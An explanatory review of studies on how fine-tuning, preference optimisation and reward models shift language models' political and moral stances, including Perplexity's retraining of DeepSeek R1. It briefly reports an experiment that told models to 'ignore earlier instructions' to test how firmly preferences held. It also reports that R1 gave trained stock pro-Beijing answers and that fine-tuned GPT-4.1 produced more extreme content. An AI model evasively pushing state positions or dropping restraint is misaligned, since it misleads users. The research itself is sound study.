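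Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on two public datasets separately. They used about 256,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They also used about 47,000 instructions with answers from Alpaca, which an older OpenAI model had written from 175 human examples.

On immigration, training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 updates out of about 6,000, so the model had already shifted by roughly the first checkpoint. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share (+0.01) but raised the share of supportive answers by 0.15. Across the other models and topics, WildChat also generally made answers more neutral and Alpaca made them more supportive.

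A base model's response may go off topic, and GPT-4o could rate it as neutral, so the change from base model to assistant is hard to interpret. Comparing the assistants trained on the two datasets avoids this problem, because both started from the same base model.

The stances in each dataset match the results. The researchers estimate that 72.3% of WildChat's examples on these topics are neutral and 67% of Alpaca's are supportive. But in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced answers, so models may have learned to decline political questions more than to weigh both sides. Supportive examples can be left-wing or right-wing, depending on the topic. Supporting climate action is usually a left-wing position and supporting the death penalty is usually a right-wing one, but a model that agreed with everything would support both.

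WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, so its refusals presumably reflect OpenAI's post-training. Anyone who fine-tunes a Meta or Alibaba model on WildChat also trains it to refuse in the same way, even if they only want it to follow instructions. Rozado had suggested that assistants might inherit ChatGPT's political lean in this way.

Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers can pass on a political leaning even when the answers have no political content. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama models to answer opinion polls as most Democrats or most Republicans do. They then had these models answer three sets of questions that didn't ask for opinions, one of them maths problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models trained on a Democratic-leaning model's answers agreed with Democrats more than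 those trained on a Republican-leaning model's answers. Experiments with religious and educational groups gave similar results.

Deleting suspicious examples may not prevent such transfer. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes an experiment on a quirk of Gemini models, which sometimes doubt that the year is 2026. When researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, it picked up the quirk. Removing the 7% of prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with those of other models removed the quirk. If political leanings behave the same way, a developer who trains on answers from another company's model may inherit that model's leanings even after removing its answers about politics.

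Supervised fine-tuning can apparently leave a stance unchanged or change it quickly, depending on what the examples contain. In the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues, a slant from Chinese state news survived fine-tuning on a small set of general instructions. The strong effect came from fine-tuning on WildChat, which is far larger and includes political discussions.

### Why ordinary preference data changed little

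Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models with PPO, DPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model. They used two popular public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, taking about 61,000 pairs of answers from each. The models' stances remained mostly stable, though some shifted by up to 0.27.

The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance. The researchers estimated the stances of both answers in each pair and found that most differences were very small. The two answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. For example, if two answers about abortion both present the arguments for and against, a rater may choose the clearer one. The model then learns to write more clearly while its stance stays the same, as the formula for reward training predicts.

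This explanation applies to the data, not to preference optimisation in general. A company's private data may contain pairs of responses that differ politically, especially if its guidelines tell raters how to judge political answers.

### Training on opposite answers

To test whether clearer contrasts mattered, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen 2.5 model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version they marked the supporting answers as preferred, and in the other the opposing ones. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance changed in two models that had first been trained on WildChat. The figures are averages over the 11 topics, calculated from the results in the paper's appendix.

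| Model | Preferred answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | Supporting | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | Opposing | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | Supporting | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B | Opposing | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |

DPO can shift political stances substantially. On abortion, it raised Llama's support by 0.84 or its opposition by 0.90, depending on which answers the researchers trained it to prefer. Most of each increase came from the neutral share, which fell sharply.

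The researchers attribute the differences to what each method optimises. PPO's penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version, and they found that a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. PPO also learns only from the model's own answers, so a model that almost never opposes immigration produces few opposing answers for it to reward.

DPO learns from the supplied pairs. For each pair, let Δ be the increase in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one since fine-tuning. DPO minimises

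−log σ(wΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and w is the weight of the penalty, which these papers call β. The loss falls as Δ grows, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers.

SimPO trains a model to give the preferred of two answers a higher average log-probability per token than the other, by a fixed margin. Bhatia and colleagues think its effects were modest because the training changes the model less once it has reached that margin.

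Their drift times cast doubt on this. SimPO raised Llama's support by at least 0.15 on six topics, and the drift time was 0.90 or more on four of them. Support on those four was therefore still approaching its peak near the end of training. If the margin had stopped the increase, support should have levelled off by then. The drift time for immigration is 0.34 in the text but 1.00 in the appendix.

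The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is another possible explanation. Following recommendations for each method, the researchers set it 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. The experiment therefore compares three typical training recipes and can't isolate the effect of their objectives.

PPO's small effect may also depend on the starting model. For Llama 3 3B fine-tuned on Alpaca, the appendix reports that PPO increased opposition by an average of 0.36 when opposing answers were preferred, compared with 0.27 for DPO. However, it gives identical magnitudes for Qwen3 4B, so at least one set must be a mistake. If the figures are right for either model, PPO doesn't always preserve the stances from fine-tuning.

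### Two claims about DPO

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already favours but moves it only partway towards others. As an example, they write that DPO changed *support* for immigration by 0.46 when the preferred answers opposed it, but their appendix shows that support fell by 0.06 and *opposition* rose by 0.46. The corrected figure fits a partial shift, but the wider results are mixed. Qwen moved about twice as far towards support as towards opposition, while Llama moved slightly further towards opposition.

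DPO can also produce only a partial shift even if it raises the log-odds of familiar and unfamiliar stances equally. If training adds 4 to the log-odds of a stance, a model that took that stance 50% of the time will now take it 98% of the time, but one that started at 2% will reach only 53%.

*Value Drifts* also states that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to the starting model, the opposite of what it reports for PPO. Unless its short training runs behaved very differently from the ideal, this is backwards. DPO training raises σ(βΔ), where Δ is how far the model has shifted, relative to the starting model, towards the preferred response over the rejected one in log-probability. To bring σ(βΔ) to 0.9, βΔ must reach about 2.2, which requires a Δ of 22 if β is 0.1 but only 2.2 if β is 1. A smaller β should therefore allow a larger change. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which uses DPO to make models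 speak for political parties, likewise describes β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Whether a later step can undo an earlier one

Liu and colleagues controlled the politics of the training data more closely. They took 200 poll questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and made 11 datasets in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to a question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

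Each model's score was the share of its partisan answers that matched the Democratic majority. On questions that the training data covered in different wording, every sequence of training steps exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For example, a model trained mostly on Democratic answers gave an even larger share of them than its data contained. Sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least.

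The researchers then tried to bring partisan models back to balance. They fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have Democratic scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each copy further on every mixture of answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning restored balance from every starting point, using mixtures with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and undoing a strong preference with DPO required a clear majority of answers from the other party. GRPO could not restore balance in some of the models with any mixture.

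This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can overwrite a political preference, while DPO adds to what is already there. DPO can produce large shifts if its data pushes firmly in one direction, but the result depends on the fine-tuned model it starts from.

Preferences from the first round of fine-tuning were also harder to change with a prompt. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched on 14% of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats, while those that were neutral after the first stage and leaned Democratic after the second switched on 39%. For Republican-leaning models, the figures were 2% and 10%.

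These models answered a poll by choosing numbered options, and in the main experiments the researchers trained them on little else. Commercial assistants write free answers and learn many tasks at once, so the exact mixtures needed to restore balance won't carry over to them.

### Evidence from OLMo and Gemini

Studies of fuller training pipelines mostly measure safety, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request, rather than political stances. They also disagree about which step matters most.

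*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) tracks the values of OLMo 3 7B Instruct through post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. The researchers could partly predict the changes during DPO from the DPO data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes. But most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often.

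Some political tests count refusals as neutral. If DPO makes a model refuse less often, its neutral share on these tests can fall and more of its political answers can show, even if the training pairs never favoured one side.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found a preference for harmless tasks that appeared only with DPO. In the test, a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request, one harmless and one harmful, and the message stops just before the result. Once any general bias toward heads or tails is averaged out, a model with no preference between the tasks should give each result equal probability. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct stayed close to equal probability after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO it favoured whichever result led to the harmless task.

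OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model, went through the same types of training but did not acquire this preference. Its DPO pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct model's pairs compared chat answers. This supports Bhatia and colleagues' explanation for political stances, which is that DPO changes a value when the preferred and rejected answers differ in a relevant way.

Experiments on Gemini suggest that supervised fine-tuning is important. In Google DeepMind's 2026 report *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Engels and colleagues gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only this step of post-training. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones, which had also gone through later training. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks, but not political opinions.

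Engels and colleagues warn against extending the result to other model families. One reader suggested that Google's later safety training may be weak, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence of what safety training can do. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining. The report attributes it to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, and the published comparison doesn't separate their effects.

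### Pretraining is missing from the comparison

Bhatia and colleagues also chose to study only post-training, though they acknowledge that values may enter a model during pretraining. They call supervised fine-tuning the "dominant driver" of a model's values, but they are ranking it only above preference optimisation, not above the pretraining corpus.

Comparing the effects of fine-tuning and the pretraining corpus would require base models trained on politically different text and then given identical post-training. Llama 3 and Qwen3 moved in similar directions when trained on the same examples, but their pretraining corpora may have similar political leanings, as the open corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied do. If so, the result doesn't show that fine-tuning outweighs pretraining. The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't provide this comparison either. Their base models chose the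 first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so the researchers couldn't measure the models' political leanings before fine-tuning.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared pretraining with the later steps, though not on politics. They gave 4,442 requests to OLMo 3 7B, each asking it to choose something at random, such as a popular butterfly, and then put each request in 30 everyday scenarios. The pretrained model had a favourite answer that persisted across the scenarios on 9.8% of the requests, and the final model on 12.6%. Favourites that depended on the original wording rose much more, from 8.0% to 38.9%. If political stances follow the same pattern, testing each question with only one wording will overstate how many lasting values come from post-training.

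## How far values can be retrained against the base model

If a developer gives the same post-training to two base models with different values, any difference that remains afterwards shows that pretraining still influences their values. If the models end up alike, post-training has overridden their starting points.

Retraining can also succeed only partly. A developer might change a model's answers about taxes in English without changing its answers about policing, or about taxes in Turkish. Even a change that reaches every topic and language might disappear when another company fine-tunes the model for customer service.

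### Freedom and love

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to score answers. Christian and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on which model the developer started from. They took ten reward models from a public leaderboard, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They gave each one 54 versions of a question asking for the greatest or worst thing ever, then ranked single-word answers by the scores it gave them. Psychologists had already sorted the words into two groups, those about agency, or individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and those about communion, or relationships ("love", "family").

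When asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The difference was of medium size, and both groups had more communion words than agency words among their top answers for the greatest thing. On average, the ten top-scoring answers of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

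These moral words are too broad to indicate policy positions. People appeal to freedom to argue for both lower taxes and abortion rights, so a high score for "freedom" doesn't predict a stance on either. The researchers also used a list of words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, which are more closely tied to political disputes. But the models that ranked these words higher as the greatest thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing, which looks more like a tendency to favour certain words than a moral preference.

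To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 of the nouns. The same split appeared in both the pretrained and post-trained versions, so it existed before Meta and Google turned the base models into assistants and before anyone trained a reward model.

They also compared the two model families without choosing the words in advance. The formula for reward training also works in reverse, so one can treat any two models as the "before" and "after" of an imaginary training run and work out which answers it must have rewarded. If the first model gives a word probability p and the second gives it q, the implied reward rises with log(q/p).

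The raw ratio exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever use. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the log-ratio is 6.9, but no user would notice. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the word's average probability:

½ (p + q) (log q − log p).

The rare word now scores about 0.000003, while a word that goes from 10% to 60% scores 0.63. Out of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" was the one that an imaginary training run would have to reward most to turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of the two families' post-trained models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

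### The same data on different bases

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Llama, Gemma and later Qwen, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 updates, and then levelled off without closing. Scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, while scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based model.

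Training runs on a second dataset used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. The gap shrank with more data and was largely gone at about 100,000 pairs. But Qwen 2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, still differed from the other two models after the largest run. In the run with 77,000 pairs, Qwen's preference seemed to grow.

Another team's two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That team used a different method, with a penalty that preserves the original model's ability to write text. The penalty may also have preserved that model's values, so these two models aren't a clean test of whether more data would close the gap.

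The figure of 100,000 comes from two small models and one pair of moral themes, and the researchers tracked the training with a single question. It therefore isn't a general estimate of how much training is needed to change a model's values. More importantly, nobody had chosen the data to change these values. Few ordinary preference pairs would require a rater to choose between freedom and love, so little in the data would have reduced the starting difference, much as Bhatia and colleagues found for political stances.

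The reward models started from post-trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The pretrained Llama and Gemma show the same split, but Meta's and Google's post-training could still have caused some of the initial gap.

A base model's values can affect an assistant twice if a developer builds both the assistant and the reward model from it. Suppose the base model's log-odds of one answer over another are +1, and the reward model inherits a difference of 0.1 between the two answers' scores. If training multiplies that difference by a β of 10, it adds another 1 to the log-odds. The assistant then favours the first answer by about 7 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1, even if human raters had no preference.

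### Honesty and kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, ran a similar comparison on assistants, using politeness as the value. In one scenario, someone who knows about baking tastes a friend's cake and privately rates it from one to five stars. The model must pick what that person would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not terrible".

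The researchers interpreted the choices with a formula that psychologists had developed for people. The probability of a remark u is proportional to

exp(α [w₁ × information(u) + w₂ × kindness(u) + w₃ × appearance(u)]).

The first term measures how well the remark conveys the true rating, and the second measures how good it makes the listener feel. The third measures how well it shows the listener the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the values the researchers estimated from each model's choices, and α sets how consistently the model picks the best remark.

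Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two preference datasets, using either PPO or DPO, for eight combinations in all. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Both models gave more weight to information when trained on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, than when trained on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout, as one would expect if training adds to different starting points.

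In one exception, all four combinations trained with PPO ended with a similar balance between the honesty and kindness that the speaker wanted to show. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may have made their results more alike. Under DPO, Qwen moved almost entirely towards honesty, while Llama kept more of a balance. Whether the base model's influence persists can therefore depend on the training method and on which value the researchers measure.

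This evidence has limits similar to the reward-model study's. Murthy and colleagues started with models that Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained, and trained them for only one pass through the data. Llama and Qwen could also keep different habits of politeness but still adopt the same position on immigration.

### Training a model to take a side

Researchers who want to change a model's politics choose data for that purpose, and usually need much less of it. For *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) collected posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning Reddit communities. They used Llama 3 70B to filter the posts and write an instruction that each could answer, which gave them 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. They also made sets of 2,800 and 2,300 preference pairs, in which the same model wrote both the preferred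 and the rejected answer.

Both kinds of data moved Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in the intended direction, as measured by GPT-4's ratings and the Political Compass. Training on the text without instructions worked less well, which may partly explain why Feng and colleagues' continued pretraining on partisan text produced mostly small shifts. Rozado's fine-tuned models had also moved left and right as intended.

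The ratings were based on only five prompts, one of which was a duplicate. Agiza and colleagues didn't test whether the models had lost any ability, but their published examples suggest that training could make replies worse. Llama wrote short, lower-case replies such as "i strongly agree" after training on real posts, but full arguments after training on the preference pairs.

Later studies looked at how training affects a model's answers on topics outside the training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used about 6,000 questions on six topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one topic at a time. Training on right-leaning answers about crime, for example, also changed a model's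 answers about race and immigration.

To find out why, the researchers compared the internal activity of the left-trained and right-trained versions of each model. About 4.35% of the neurons they examined differed strongly regardless of the training topic, and another 0.65% differed only for particular topics. Copying the first group's activity from a right-trained model into the original model moved its answers right on every topic. Copying the second group's activity mainly affected answers on the topic those neurons were linked to.

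The researchers then froze the general political neurons during training, so that only the rest of the model could change. In Llama 3.1 8B, their measure of carry-over fell from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing random neurons didn't reduce it. Zhang and colleagues report a 20.6% improvement, but that figure matches the absolute drop of 0.21, and in proportion carry-over fell by about a third. Most of it remained, so these neurons are only part of the explanation. The grammar and relevance of the answers hardly changed, but these scores are weak evidence of whether a model can still do mathematics or write code.

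The test may also exaggerate how firmly the models held their new positions. Its prompts asked for a response with a political leaning, and the judge had to label every answer left or right, so a model that would normally give a balanced answer could appear to have switched sides.

### Fifty examples of workplace advice

Fine-tuning can shift a model's political values even when the training data aren't openly partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry, academic prose, but they leaned left or right. The models' answers also shifted on criminal justice, the environment and other topics the training data didn't mention. Smaller sets of practical advice had almost as much effect. In the table, positive numbers are shifts to the left,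 averaged over political and social topics outside the training data.

| Training data | Examples | Model | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | GPT-4.1 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | GPT-4.1 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | GPT-4.1 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | GPT-4.1 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | GPT-4.1 | +0.15 |
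| Left-leaning economics | 200 | Gemma 3 12B | +0.09 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | Gemma 3 12B | −0.04 |

The models' answers also shifted on questions about holidays and food, but hardly changed on trivial ones, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Except for one model trained on false claims about food safety, every model scored within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities would miss the change.

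Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of training on them. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other topics. The carry-over between topics fits the selection view, but fine-tuning moved the models much further than prompting did.

Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the model's restraint as well as shifted its politics. After training on right-leaning economics, the model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to draw out extreme right-wing content, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the equivalent left-wing questions. If the model had only become more conservative, it should not have become more likely to produce left-wing extremism.

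Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the effect of the political training, but unevenly. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten political and social categories, while the right-trained model differed significantly in only two. This may be because ordinary assistant answers lean slightly left, as the original model's did, and so counteract right-leaning training more than left-leaning training. The researchers didn't test this.

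The results show that a developer can easily change a finished assistant's politics, often more widely than intended. Weeber and colleagues found that political training in English carried over to four other European languages. But these experiments can't show how much the base model matters, because each compares the effects of opposite training data on the same model. Gemma moved less than GPT-4.1, but the two differ in size, post-training and fine-tuning method as well as pretraining data. A model's starting stance can also matter, as it did when Liu and colleagues used DPO on strongly partisan models.

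### Taking Beijing's positions out of DeepSeek R1

In 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to remove Chinese censorship. The censorship was in the model's weights, since it persisted when users ran R1 on their own computers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that triggered the censorship but that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused outright on only 2.7% of them. On the rest, it gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has always been part of Chinese territory. Removing the censorship therefore meant changing the model's stances as well as getting it to answer.

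R1 gave both kinds of response without the written reasoning it normally produces. This suggests that DeepSeek had trained R1 to respond to certain topics in a fixed way, and that R1 did not reach Beijing's position by reasoning from what it had read.

According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered 40,000 prompts in several languages that had led to censored answers. They then trained R1 on new answers with reasoning. In an example from eWeek, R1 had restated China's claim to Taiwan when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The retrained model, R1 1776, instead analysed the financial risks, including possible Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

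The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* calls its answers "unbiased" and says that the model kept its reasoning ability. Perplexity ran the evaluation behind these claims itself. Human annotators and other models judged, on more than 1,000 examples, whether R1 1776 evaded the question or gave an overly sanitised response. A model can pass such a test by answering fully from any political position. Perplexity also hasn't disclosed where its new answers came from, so users can't check whether it replaced the Chinese government's positions with neutral ones or with the US government's.

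DeepSeek had already post-trained R1 when Perplexity began retraining it. If the retraining worked as described, one company can replace political behaviour that another trained into a model. This doesn't show that post-training can overcome a position learned in pretraining, because R1's pretraining data may have included plenty of critical text about Tiananmen and Taiwan. In that case, Perplexity only had to stop the model from withholding what it had already learned.

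### Whether the old values come back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a post-trained model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour when someone trains it further. They call this elasticity. They reason that the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. Because a model has a limited number of parameters, it compresses several datasets best overall by favouring the largest.

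They then ask what happens when a developer adds a small new dataset. Under their assumptions, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If N is the size of a dataset and Δ is how far the model moves away from it, then

N(pretraining) × Δ(pretraining) ≈ N(post-training) × Δ(post-training),

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, the disturbance damages what the model learned in post-training about 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

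The theorem assumes the model learns all the data together. In practice, developers train in stages, and catastrophic forgetting of the earlier data reduces the larger corpus's advantage.

To test whether models resist retraining, researchers fine-tuned Llama base models, saved three copies along the way, and trained each copy on answers written by an earlier or later one. Training on an earlier copy's answers always gave a lower training loss than training on a later copy's, as resistance would predict. However, some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the lower loss might only mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable text.

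Ji and colleagues tested for rebound more directly by training Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews wrote the most positive text at first, but lost this tendency fastest and ended up more negative than the others. The decline then slowed. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe answers. The early drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of a small model, TinyLlama, that had seen more pretraining data.

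These results fit a pull back towards pretraining, but the second round of training always pushed in the opposite direction from the first. Some of the fall would have happened without any elasticity, because the model was learning from negative reviews. Training on something unrelated, such as arithmetic, would separate the two explanations. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and links the strongest reversion to examples that differ most from what the post-trained model would predict. That work also concerns safety, not politics.

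For political values, the evidence is indirect and mixed. Feng and colleagues failed to make RoBERTa extreme, which fits the claim that a small addition to a large training corpus changes a model little. The Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues fits that claim less well. The Chinese news was a minute fraction of Llama 2's training data, so elasticity suggests that the general fine-tuning that followed should have mostly erased its slant, but the slant survived. The results from the partisan models that Liu and colleagues rebalanced are inconclusive because the second round of fine-tuning trained the models directly on political answers.

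A better test would start with two base models whose political leanings differ measurably. Researchers could train copies of each to the left and to the right with different amounts of data, then fine-tune all the copies on mathematics or coding and measure their politics again. If elasticity applies to politics, the most heavily trained copies should drift back fastest, each towards its own base model's position. If all the copies keep their new positions, the base model's leaning matters much less once a developer has deliberately replaced it.
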